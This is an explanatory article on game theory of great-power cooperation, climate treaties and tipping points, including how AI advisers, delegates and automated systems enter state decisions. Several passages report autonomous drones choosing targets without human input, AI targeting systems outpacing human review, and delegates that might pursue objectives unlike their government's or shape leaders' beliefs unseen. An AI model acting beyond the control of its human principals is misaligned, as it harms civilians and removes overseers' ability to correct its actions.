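# Game theory of cooperation and conflict between great powers when AI takes part in decisions

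## Games between states and the ways AI enters their decisions

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose result for each party depends on the others' choices as well as its own. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the field in 1944 with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Scholars of international relations took it up within about a decade, because what a country gains by cutting its emissions, building missiles or standing firm over a border depends on what its rivals do. Game theorists have used it to work out when great powers cooperate against shared dangers, such as climate change and pandemics, and when their disputes end in war.

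Most of these models date from a time when people made every important decision. In 2026 armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets and propose strikes, and at least one drone in the war in Ukraine appears to have chosen its own target. Probably only some of the older conclusions still hold, and identifying them requires checking what each model assumes.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

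In a game between states, the states are the players. A strategy is a player's plan for every situation that could arise in the game. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, which may include security, money, prestige and the welfare of foreigners. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random among their strategies. An equilibrium need not be good for any player.

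No court can penalize a nuclear power for breaking an agreement the way it can penalize a firm for breaking a contract. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, give this as the reason theorists of interstate conflict favor non-cooperative games, in which players cannot bind themselves to a joint plan. An agreement between great powers therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that it is an equilibrium in which each side does best by keeping the agreement as long as the other side does.

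### Three small games

In each game below, two states, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists A's payoff first. The games all use the same four numbers and differ only in where those numbers appear in the table.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A thinks that B will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 3p to A, and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always larger. So both sides defect and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both cooperated. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because the gain from defecting is 1 + p, which is largest when A is surest that B will cooperate. According to Zagare and Slantchev, conflict scholars saw early that this could explain arms races that cost both sides heavily and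 left neither any safer.

Swapping the 5 and the 3 gives a coordination game, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This version is the stag hunt, or trust dilemma. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, either can hunt hares alone, and a hunter who waits for the stag by himself goes hungry. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, and so is mutual defection. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 5p to A and defecting is worth 1 + 2p, so A cooperates if p is at least one third. Two states that both prefer mutual cooperation can still end up with 1 each if neither is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

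Chicken comes from the prisoner's dilemma by swapping the 1 and the 0 instead:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. To cooperate is to back down and to defect is to hold firm, and both sides do worst if both hold firm. A holds firm if it thinks the chance that B will back down is above one third. This reverses the stag hunt, where A cooperates if it thinks B is likely enough to cooperate. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one side backs down and the other holds firm, and each side prefers the one in which the other backs down. In the third, each side chooses at random and backs down with probability 1/3, so both hold firm with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9.

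Cold War strategists thought of nuclear crises as games of chicken. In that game, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver can still steer. According to Zagare and Slantchev, some of these strategists recommended giving up control in this way, as well as feigning irrationality, but some game theorists considered the whole line of thought an abuse of game theory.

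Experts often disagree about which game a real dispute resembles, because nobody can observe payoffs directly. An arms race is a prisoner's dilemma if each state would most like to be the only one with the weapon, and a stag hunt if each would most like a world without it. The two games differ only in the order of each state's top two outcomes, but they call for very different remedies. Reassuring the rival may be enough in a stag hunt, but it achieves nothing in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and in chicken it can encourage the rival to push harder.

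### When the game repeats

Great powers face each other year after year, and this repetition can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next period relative to the present one. Suppose each state cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever.

A state that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every period, which is worth

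3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A state that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every period after that, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a defector gains today, and the denominator is the difference between the temptation and punishment payoffs. The threat behind the rule is also believable, because once the other side has switched to permanent defection, defecting is the best reply.

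The threshold depends on the assumptions. At 0.5, it looks easy to meet if a period is a year, since few governments value next year at less than half of this one. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 9, the threshold becomes 6/8, or 0.75. With the temptation still at 5, if a defector goes unnoticed for one extra period, it collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, so the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5 and the threshold is about 0.71. The discount factor also has to account for the chance that the relationship ends. And if both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

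Even where the condition holds, it makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two states that each plan to defect forever are also in equilibrium, at any discount factor. Zagare and Slantchev describe how slowly the field established that repetition can sustain cooperation. Theorists suspected it in the 1950s, and Michael Taylor demonstrated it for a restricted set of strategies in 1976. In the 1980s, Robert Axelrod found that cooperators can gain a foothold among egoists if they deal mostly with one another. Optimists and pessimists about international institutions interpret these findings in opposite ways, and both readings are defensible because the mathematics does not determine which equilibrium the players reach.

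### The state as a single actor

All of this treats a state as one rational actor with one set of payoffs, but real states contain presidents, generals, ministries, legislatures and voters who want different things. Even if each of them is rational, the group may have no consistent ranking of its options. Suppose a president prefers a strike to sanctions and sanctions to talks. The generals prefer sanctions to talks and talks to a strike, and the legislature prefers talks to a strike and a strike to sanctions. By two votes to one, a strike then beats sanctions, sanctions beat talks, and talks beat a strike, so no single set of payoffs can represent the state's preferences.

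Modelers partly address this problem by including domestic politics in the leader's payoffs. Zagare and Slantchev describe work by James Fearon in which a leader who would suffer politically at home for backing down can make threats that foreigners believe. Other scholars then asked why voters would punish a bluff, and the question is still disputed. Treating a state as a single actor is probably a decent approximation when one leader decides in a short crisis. It is a poor one when an outcome emerges from a long chain of offices, and such chains now include AI systems.

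### Adviser, delegate, automated execution

Where AI enters a state's decisions matters more for the theory than how sophisticated the software is. An AI adviser recommends an action, and a human then decides. An AI delegate chooses on the state's behalf, so the last human decision is to delegate. In automated execution, people decide beforehand how to respond to a given event, and a system carries out that response without a further human decision.

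The best-documented advisory system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military used in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It identified targets and the unit best placed to hit each one, and it proposed a course of action, including which munitions to use. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

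Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) compares this with how US forces normally choose targets. A commander asks for options. Intelligence officers build a database of thousands of possible targets, with a list of places not to hit, such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on consequences, planners turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. Maven compresses several of these steps, but Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target, so formally Maven only advises.

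The pace of the strikes makes that harder to accept. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or roughly one every minute and a half. Many officers work in parallel, so this rate does not show how much time was spent on each target. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that the windows for human review are exceedingly small. If officers approve whatever the system proposes, it is in effect a delegate rather than an adviser.

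One strike on the first day hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed between 156 and 175 people, depending on the report, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighboring military base. According to Defense One, the Defense Intelligence Agency missed the change, and Central Command, which ran the campaign, failed to catch the error. AI's role is unclear. Klare cites officials who blamed human error rather than new technology, while O'Connor cites press reports that include over-reliance on AI among the causes. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. On either account, the strike is difficult to read as a move that "the United States" chose, which illustrates the objection to treating a state as a single actor.

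The clearest case of a delegate comes from Ukraine. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ukrainian investigators who examined this wreck and others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the drone's final target. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that experts think these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. Much of the evidence comes from one party to the war, so it warrants some caution. Russia also may not have been the first to use such drones. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, relays a Ukrainian developer's account of a trial near Bakhmut about two years earlier,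 in which drones lost contact with their operators, then searched for targets and attacked them on their own.

Choosing what to hit, as these drones do, is very different from choosing whether to fight. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) distinguish tactical decisions by systems in the field from strategic decisions by systems far from it, such as a planning program that warns of an imminent attack. They also point out that tactical decisions could escalate into strategic ones. For example, two automated border patrols might accidentally start firing on each other, leaving their states in a conflict that neither had chosen.

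Automated execution is the oldest of these roles and needs no modern AI. Because a human would be too slow, the Phalanx gun on US warships can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Nuclear strategists usually cite Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, though most accounts include a human crew in the launch process.

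### How far states have gone by late 2026

AI advisers are in routine use, at least in the United States, where the Pentagon moved in March 2026 to make Maven a long-term program. AI delegates remain rare. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in select instances but have not been widely rolled out. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US general, saw no evidence as of September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its launch decisions. The US and Chinese presidents had made a nonbinding agreement in 2024 that humans should keep control of those decisions. Shanahan was more concerned that AI in ordinary intelligence and warning systems will shape what leaders believe in a nuclear crisis, possibly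 without their knowledge.

No treaty makes any of this binding. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven states led a push to negotiate binding rules for autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the conference's 128 parties decide by consensus, so opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia blocked the proposal. Experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Even a binding text would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that states would have to prefer complying with it, and the states whose compliance matters most are the ones that objected.

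### Preferences, information and commitment

The results for the three games depend on assumptions that AI could make false. One is that whoever chooses acts on the state's own payoffs, which are the ones in the table. Feldstein complained to O'Connor that the targeting systems in the Iran war served to generate as many valuable targets as possible and did not address whether more strikes would bring victory. A delegate with such an objective would act on different payoffs from its government's, and so would be playing a different game.

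The games also assume that each side knows the other's payoffs and, in the repeated game, notices a defection at once. Better surveillance could shorten the delay that raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.71, but a false warning could set off punishment for a defection that never happened.

The remaining assumption is that no state in these models can bind itself in advance, so a promise or threat is credible only if the state will still want to carry it out when the time comes. Clarke and Whittlestone mention AI tools for writing commitment contracts, such as a promise to disarm that takes effect only if enough others make it too. Automated execution might bind a state in a cruder way. In chicken, installing a system that nobody can switch off is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which pressures the other driver to swerve but causes a crash if both drivers do it.

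## Climate agreements and the temptation to free ride

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions resembles a prisoner's dilemma with about 200 players. Each state pays the full cost of its own cuts, but every state shares the benefit, so each is tempted to free ride, or benefit from others' efforts without contributing. A group of states can still sign a treaty without the rest, but the treaty must be self-enforcing. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett uses this term to mean that states must want both to sign the treaty and to carry out its terms.

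In the early 1990s, economists studied free riding on climate agreements with a model of how firms form cartels. The model's best-known prediction is that at most three countries will join an agreement.

### How many states join

Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) gives a simple model with identical states and two stages. First, each state decides whether to join the agreement. Then the members choose the emission cuts that maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

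Let x be a state's abatement, meaning how far it cuts emissions below the level it would choose on its own. Each unit spares every other state damage worth c. The state's own net cost is bx²/2, where b measures how quickly further cuts become expensive. Its payoff is therefore

c × (total abatement by the other states) − bx²/2.

An outsider chooses x = 0, because any extra abatement costs it something and brings it nothing. In a treaty with m members, one more unit from a member is worth (m − 1)c to the others and costs bx at the margin. The members set these equal, so each abates

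x = (m − 1)c/b.

A member that stays receives the benefit of abatement by m − 1 others and pays for its own, which leaves it with (m − 1)²c²/2b. If it leaves, the remaining m − 1 members each abate only (m − 2)c/b, and the leaver gets (m − 1)(m − 2)c²/b. Staying is at least as good when (m − 1)/2 ≥ m − 2, or

m ≤ 3.

With ten states and b = c = 1, the payoffs are:

| Members | Abatement by each member | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves | Payoff to each outsider |
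|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 72 | – |

Under a three-member treaty, each member gets 2 and each outsider gets 6. A fourth state would drop from 6 to 4.5 by joining, so it stays out. If all ten joined, each would get 40.5, but a single defector would get 72, because the other nine would still abate 8 each. The three-member treaty produces a combined payoff of 48, out of a possible 405. (A treaty of two is also an equilibrium, since a third state is exactly indifferent, and so is no treaty at all.)

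In this model, the values of b and c don't affect how many members the treaty has. Every payoff is a multiple of c²/b, so if c, the climate damage per unit, doubles, the payoffs from staying and from leaving both quadruple, and whichever choice was better remains better. The loss from failing to cooperate also quadruples, from 357 to 1,428, but the treaty gains no members.

### What could make the treaty larger

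The limit of three members depends partly on how the cost of abatement rises. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, split a state's net gain from joining into two steps. First, the newcomer raises its abatement to the level of the existing members, which costs it more than it gains. Then all the members abate more because the treaty now serves one more state, which benefits the newcomer. If the cost of each extra unit of abatement rises at a steady or accelerating rate, the second step is too small to support more than three members. If the rise slows as abatement increases, a slightly larger treaty leads to much more abatement, and a stable treaty can be any size. Such a slowdown is plausible where a country can switch between coal, gas and solar power.

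Cheaper technology doesn't always help, however. Karp and Simon discuss Barrett's example, in which each state can abate at most one unit, at a cost of k, and each unit is worth 1 to every state, including the one that abates. Members of the agreement abate only if there are at least k of them. When k is 4.5, five states join, and none leaves, because the other four would then stop abating. If an invention reduces k to 1.5, two members are enough and everyone else free rides. With ten states, the combined payoff falls from 27.5 to 17.

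Another questionable assumption is that a state considering leaving expects all the other members to stay. Suppose that states instead foresee further departures, and that a state that leaves can't return. A treaty of four is still unstable, since a member that leaves gets 6 instead of 4.5 and the other three stay. But that makes a treaty of five stable. If one member left, another would follow, and the first would end up with 6 instead of its present 8. The same reasoning rules out six and seven and makes eight stable. In the ten-state example, a treaty of eight achieves a combined payoff of 308, about three quarters of the maximum. (With these payoffs the next stable size is 12, while Harstad, using figures from Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra, gives 13 and then 20.)

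Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022), in *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, found much the same in a calibrated model of the world economy and climate. Large treaties were stable, and several could coexist. Assuming farsighted countries seems more realistic for great powers, whose diplomats surely think about what others will do next. But each state must also trust the others to foresee the same chain of departures from a treaty. AI advisers might make that more likely if they all calculated the chain in the same way.

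The length of a treaty also affects how much states invest in renewable energy. In Harstad's account, a state that has already built plenty of it can cut emissions cheaply, so it ends up with a tighter emission cap in the next negotiation. States foresee this and invest less, which economists call a hold-up problem. A series of short treaties can therefore leave everyone worse off than no treaty. Long treaties encourage investment, but they fix the caps before anyone knows how severe the damage will be or what technology will cost. For short treaties, Harstad advises deeper cuts, since a tight cap gives states a reason to invest.

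The hold-up problem can also hold a treaty together. If one member leaves, the others can sign a short treaty and wait for it to come back. Meanwhile they invest less and emit more, which hurts the state that left. In Harstad's model, leaving then doesn't pay as long as

m ≤ 3 + 2δ/(χ − δ),

where δ is the discount factor and χ, which must be larger than δ here, is the cost of building clean energy relative to the cost of using less energy. With δ = 0.9, the limit is 4 members when χ is 2, and 12 when χ is 1.1. The remaining members must also prefer waiting to locking in a treaty without the leaver, which is harder to believe when the treaty is already large. And the result is sensitive to timing. Harstad cites work by Eichner and Kollenbach in which short treaties cause no hold-up problem, and there the small coalition returns.

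The most direct remedy is to penalize states that stay out. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed that states form climate clubs, whose members would put tariffs on imports from outsiders. In the ten-state example, a member of the full treaty gains 31.5 by leaving, so a trade penalty of at least 31.5 would keep it in. But whether a state stays now depends on the size of the climate stakes. If climate damage per unit doubles, the gain from leaving rises to 126, while the loss from reduced trade stays the same.

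Harstad doubts that states would keep up economic sanctions for long, because imposing them is costly, but he thinks market access may be one of the few inducements available. The United States and China would be especially expensive for a club to penalize, and no climate treaty can achieve much without them. Karp and Simon argue that large treaties can succeed without external punishment, contrary to the common view, because their cost curves are flatter.

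### Joining and complying

A state can also sign a treaty and then cheat. In the ten-state example, a state that openly stays out gets 72, because the other nine each reduce their abatement from 9 to 8. A state that signs and then abates nothing gets 81, because the others each keep abating 9 until they notice.

The usual answer is to repeat the game with the same threat as in the prisoner's dilemma, that nobody will abate again once somebody cheats. With all ten states in the treaty, complying is worth 40.5 in every period and cheating is worth 81 once, so complying pays if 40.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 81, or δ ≥ 0.5. This threshold is the same for any number of members. If states are patient enough, a treaty that includes every state is therefore no harder to enforce than a small one, which is very different from the result m ≤ 3.

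Poor detection raises the threshold here too. Harstad lets the others notice a defection only with probability q, and if the punishment is permanent, the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

When the probability of detection, q, is 0.5, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.67, and when q is 0.25, δ must be at least 0.8. Even if detection is certain, a single period of punishment is never enough, because the cheater gains 40.5 now and loses 40.5 later, when it is worth less. Two periods are enough if δ is at least 0.62.

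Harstad also shows that technology can support compliance. A state with plenty of clean energy gains less from burning extra coal, so the best treaty may require more investment in clean energy than the climate benefits alone would justify.

The weak point of this approach is the threat to punish cheating. After one state cheats, the other nine could each get 32 per period by continuing without it, but they get nothing if they punish it. They would therefore have strong reasons to forgive the cheater or continue without it. Much of the disagreement between optimistic and pessimistic models of climate treaties is about whether the nine would continue, as the two-stage model assumes, or punish, as the repeated game assumes.

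### Generous delegates

The analysis so far has assumed that each state cares only about itself. But a government might let an AI delegate set its emissions, and the developers might well build that delegate to care about foreigners too. This could weaken the incentive to stay in a climate treaty. A member stays partly because the others would abate less if it left, but delegates that care about outsiders would keep abating for its sake. Harstad reports that altruism when states set emissions can shrink a coalition for this reason, while altruism when they decide whether to join can enlarge it.

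The ten-state example shows how much the placement matters. Suppose that a decision-maker gives the payoffs of other states a weight of 0.1 instead of zero, while treaty members still count one another's payoffs fully when they set emissions:

| Where the weight of 0.1 applies | Members | Total abatement | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3 | 6 | 48 |
| Only when treaty members set emissions | 2 | 3.6 | 29 |
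| When any state sets emissions | 0 | 9 | 77 |
| Only when states decide whether to join | 5 | 20 | 140 |

If only treaty members use generous delegates, three members would each abate 2.7 and receive a payoff of about 1.8, but a member that left would receive 3.6. The treaty therefore shrinks to two states, leaving the world worse off than with selfish delegates. If all ten states use generous delegates, no treaty survives, but each state abates 0.9 on its own, and their total abatement exceeds what the treaty achieved with selfish delegates. Generosity helps most when it affects the decision to join, but a government that delegates only its emissions choices still decides for itself whether to join.

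*International Environmental Agreements under Other-regarding Preferences* (Glaus and Winkler, 2026) studied a related motive, dislike of unequal payoffs. With this motive, treaty members abated less than selfish members would, outsiders abated more, and treaties usually grew only modestly. Most of the improvement came from outsiders, as it does in the ten-state example when every state uses a generous delegate.

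In some models where members set their emissions before outsiders do, the effect reverses and generosity makes treaties slightly larger. Still, a government has reason to be wary of being the only one to adopt a generous delegate. A safer design might be a delegate that is generous to fellow members but becomes less generous when one of them leaves, although it would look less kind.

### Kyoto and Paris

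There have been only two global treaties on emissions, and Harstad concedes that two data points are too few to settle much. The first, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, legally required developed countries to cut emissions to an average of 5 percent below 1990 levels but required nothing of China or India, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*. The United States withdrew in 2001, saying the protocol was not in its economic interest. Thirty-seven countries committed to cuts, but one of them, Canada, found compliance costly and withdrew in 2011.

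Economists call this kind of mismatch, between a predicted three countries and an actual thirty-seven, the paradox of international agreements. Part of the explanation is that members of the European Union cannot easily opt out of a treaty that the rest of the Union has joined, so they don't make the independent decisions that the model assumes. Some commitments were also light. Russia, for example, only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level. The model fits the pattern of participation better, since the world's largest emitter at the time stayed out and let others cut their emissions.

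The Paris Agreement of 2015 has 195 signatories, each of which writes its own pledge, and the pledges are not legally binding. Harstad represents this by supposing that members give one another's payoffs a weight w below 1 when they set their cuts. Each then abates w(m − 1)c/b, and leaving doesn't pay as long as

m ≤ 1 + 2/w.

With w = 1, the limit is again three. With w = 2/9, all ten states in the example join. Each abates 2, as in the three-member treaty, so the combined payoff rises from 48 to 160. Cheating is also less tempting, so a discount factor of only 1/9 can enforce the treaty. An unambitious treaty can therefore achieve a higher combined payoff than an ambitious one, although 160 is still far below 405.

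The Paris Agreement looks broad and shallow. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya, counted 167 parties that had submitted new pledges. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the current pledges would cut global emissions by 11–15 percent between 2025 and 2035, even if every country kept its promise. A 45 percent cut is needed to return to 1.5°C of warming by the end of the century after the smallest possible overshoot. According to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), warming would reach 2.6°C by 2100 with the pledges and 2.8°C on the world's current path, while the agreement aims to keep it well below 2°C.

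As of early December 2026, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement. Its withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The country is also due to leave the underlying UN climate convention on February 27, 2027, and a state must belong to the convention to rejoin Paris. US emissions rose in 2025 by the equivalent of 133 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which ABC News reports was a far larger increase than any other country's.

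The other states did not abandon their own efforts in response. Sadasivam (2025), in *2025*, describes a world led by China that raced to build renewables while the United States isolated itself. This fits the two-stage model, in which the remaining members carry on, much better than it fits the threat of a general collapse. It is less clear whether the withdrawal was free riding. A government that thinks warming does little harm has a low c of its own and would leave even if it had no wish to exploit anyone. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, argue that unstable and polarized politics can increase the number of signatories, because policymakers want future policy to be greener than the policy they are tempted to choose in office. The American case suggests that such a commitment is weak if the next government can withdraw.

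China remains a party to the Paris Agreement and has pledged to cut emissions by at least 7 percent by 2035. Analysts consider that target easily achievable, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming*. Meeting it may therefore involve little cooperation in the sense of Harstad's model, where abatement includes only cuts beyond what a state would make for its own sake. A solar farm that China builds because solar power is cheap does not count. The Antalya draft credits collective progress with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C in some projections made before Paris to about 2.6°C. But it also notes the large fall in the cost of renewable energy, and nobody knows how much of the improvement would have happened without a treaty.

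## Tipping points, pandemics and the problem of coordination

The model in which at most three states join a climate treaty assumes that damage builds up smoothly, so each unit of abatement is worth as much as the one before. Some climate damage may instead come in a jump. An ice sheet that shrinks past a certain point, for example, may go on collapsing even if emissions stop. If states know where such a tipping point lies, they have much less reason to free ride, because a state that does less than its share could bring the catastrophe on itself.

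### A known threshold

Suppose that ten states can prevent a catastrophe by contributing a total of 100 units of effort, and that any smaller total achieves nothing. Each unit reduces the contributing state's payoff by 1, and the catastrophe would reduce every state's payoff by 15.

If the other nine states give 10 units each, the tenth gives 10 too, because it would lose 15 if it gave less. This is an equilibrium. If the others give nothing, a state would have to give 100 to avoid losing 15, so it also gives nothing. This is an equilibrium too, but each state loses 15 units instead of giving 10.

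The game is a stag hunt with ten players. Suppose a state thinks that the other nine will all give 10 with probability p, and that otherwise the total will fall short. It then loses 10 + 15(1 − p) on average if it gives 10, and 15 if it gives nothing. It therefore gives if p is at least two thirds. If the other nine decide independently, each must be about 96 percent likely to give for p to reach two thirds.

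States can coordinate their contributions by talking first, because a state that expects the others to give has no reason to break its own promise. *Avoiding dangerous climate change is possible* (Barrett, 2011) describes a similar game, in which contributing €14 pays if every other country does so but not if four or fewer do. All the countries prefer the outcome in which everyone contributes, so their problem is coordinating on it. They may still argue about shares, because in the ten-state example any division of the 100 units is an equilibrium as long as no state gives more than 15.

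### An uncertain threshold

Now suppose the threshold could lie anywhere from 50 to 150, with every value equally likely. Within that range, an extra unit of effort lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The state that makes this effort gives up 1 and reduces its expected loss by only 0.01 × 15, or 0.15. Each state therefore does best by giving nothing, whatever it expects the others to do, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing.

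More generally, if the range is W units wide, an extra unit saves the state that contributes it at most 15/W, which is more than 1 only if W is less than 15. That unit saves the ten states together up to ten times as much. Reaching the top of the range takes 100 + W/2 units in total and makes the states completely safe, avoiding a loss of 150. This is worthwhile for the group if W is less than 100, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma when W is between 15 and 100.

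| Threshold | Saving to one state from an extra unit | Cost to each state of complete safety | Equilibrium effort by each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | – | 10 | 10 or 0 |
| 95 to 105 | 1.50 | 10.5 | 10.5 or 0 |
| 70 to 130 | 0.25 | 13 | 0 |
| 50 to 150 | 0.15 | 15 | 0 |

The range from 70 to 130 is the clearest failure of cooperation, because each state would pay 13 to avoid losing 15, but none does. When the range is 50 to 150, complete safety costs as much as the catastrophe, so the states lose nothing by failing to cooperate.

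Uncertainty about the damage, by contrast, does not change the behavior of states that care about average losses. They act the same way whether each would lose exactly 15 in the catastrophe or anything from 10 to 20, with an average of 15.

### Experiments with tipping points

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested these predictions on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. The students played for real money in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game. Each player started with €31 and could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Before deciding how much to contribute, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

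In the basic version the threshold was 150 chips. If the members of a group split this equally, each would end up with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody contributed. Eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe, and each of the other two failed because a single player broke a pledge. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

In the other two versions, players knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, and in one of them the loss also varied. Players could have guaranteed safety and still kept about €30 each. But catastrophe was certain in 16 of these 20 groups, and in the other four it was at least 80 percent likely and did happen. When only the threshold was uncertain, players pledged an average of 15.8 chips each, slightly more than the 14.7 in the basic version, but contributed only 7.7. This was more than the theory's prediction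 of zero, but the average group still fell well short of the lowest possible threshold.

The sequel looked for the width at which cooperation breaks down. In this game an expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so the dividing line is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, with ten groups of ten students for each:

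| Threshold in chips | Width | Outcome for the ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 0 | 8 safe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 safe, 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None safe | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None safe | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None safe, 1 with a 7% chance | 18% |

The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those of 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same sessions. The new evidence is in the middle three rows, and it fits the theory very well. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to destroy cooperation.

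Real negotiators meet repeatedly, and their information improves over time. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 per round. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, but before the sixth round some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

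| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The wide warning didn't help. The fall from 42 to 38 percent isn't clear evidence of harm, since it arises partly because the first $84 contributed no longer made a group any safer. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the later rounds. Its effect on the chance of success was not statistically significant, though with ten groups per version the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Only two of the ten groups reached the $132 that made a group completely safe, although the average group fell short by less than $2 per player.

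The players were equals in small groups, playing for small sums, so the exact widths shouldn't be applied to climate policy. The finding that seems likely to generalize is that uncertainty about where a threshold lies does far more harm than uncertainty about what happens after crossing it.

### What better forecasts could change

None of these experiments involved AI, so applying them to AI forecasting is an inference. If states behave as the students did, most improvements in forecasting would make no difference. In the ten-state example, narrowing the range from 60 units to 20 leaves every state free riding, but narrowing it further to 10 makes full effort an equilibrium. Giving nothing also remains an equilibrium, so someone still has to organize the effort.

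The states would also have to believe the same forecast. Suppose that five of them rely on an AI adviser that puts the threshold at exactly 90, and the other five rely on one that puts it at 110. If all ten believed the same number, they could give 9 each or 11 each. With divided beliefs, neither total is an equilibrium:

- If the total is 110, the states that believe in 90 think 20 units are wasted and cut back. The other five would have to give 22 each, which is more than the 15 they stand to lose.
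- If the total is 90, the states that believe in 110 think the whole effort is futile and give nothing. The other five would have to give 18 each, which is also too much.

If states don't randomize their strategies, the only equilibrium is for none of them to contribute anything, even though each is certain where the threshold is and thinks it worth avoiding. A forecast that rival powers share may therefore do more good than more accurate forecasts that each keeps for its own leaders, so joint models, or at least models that both sides can inspect, look valuable.

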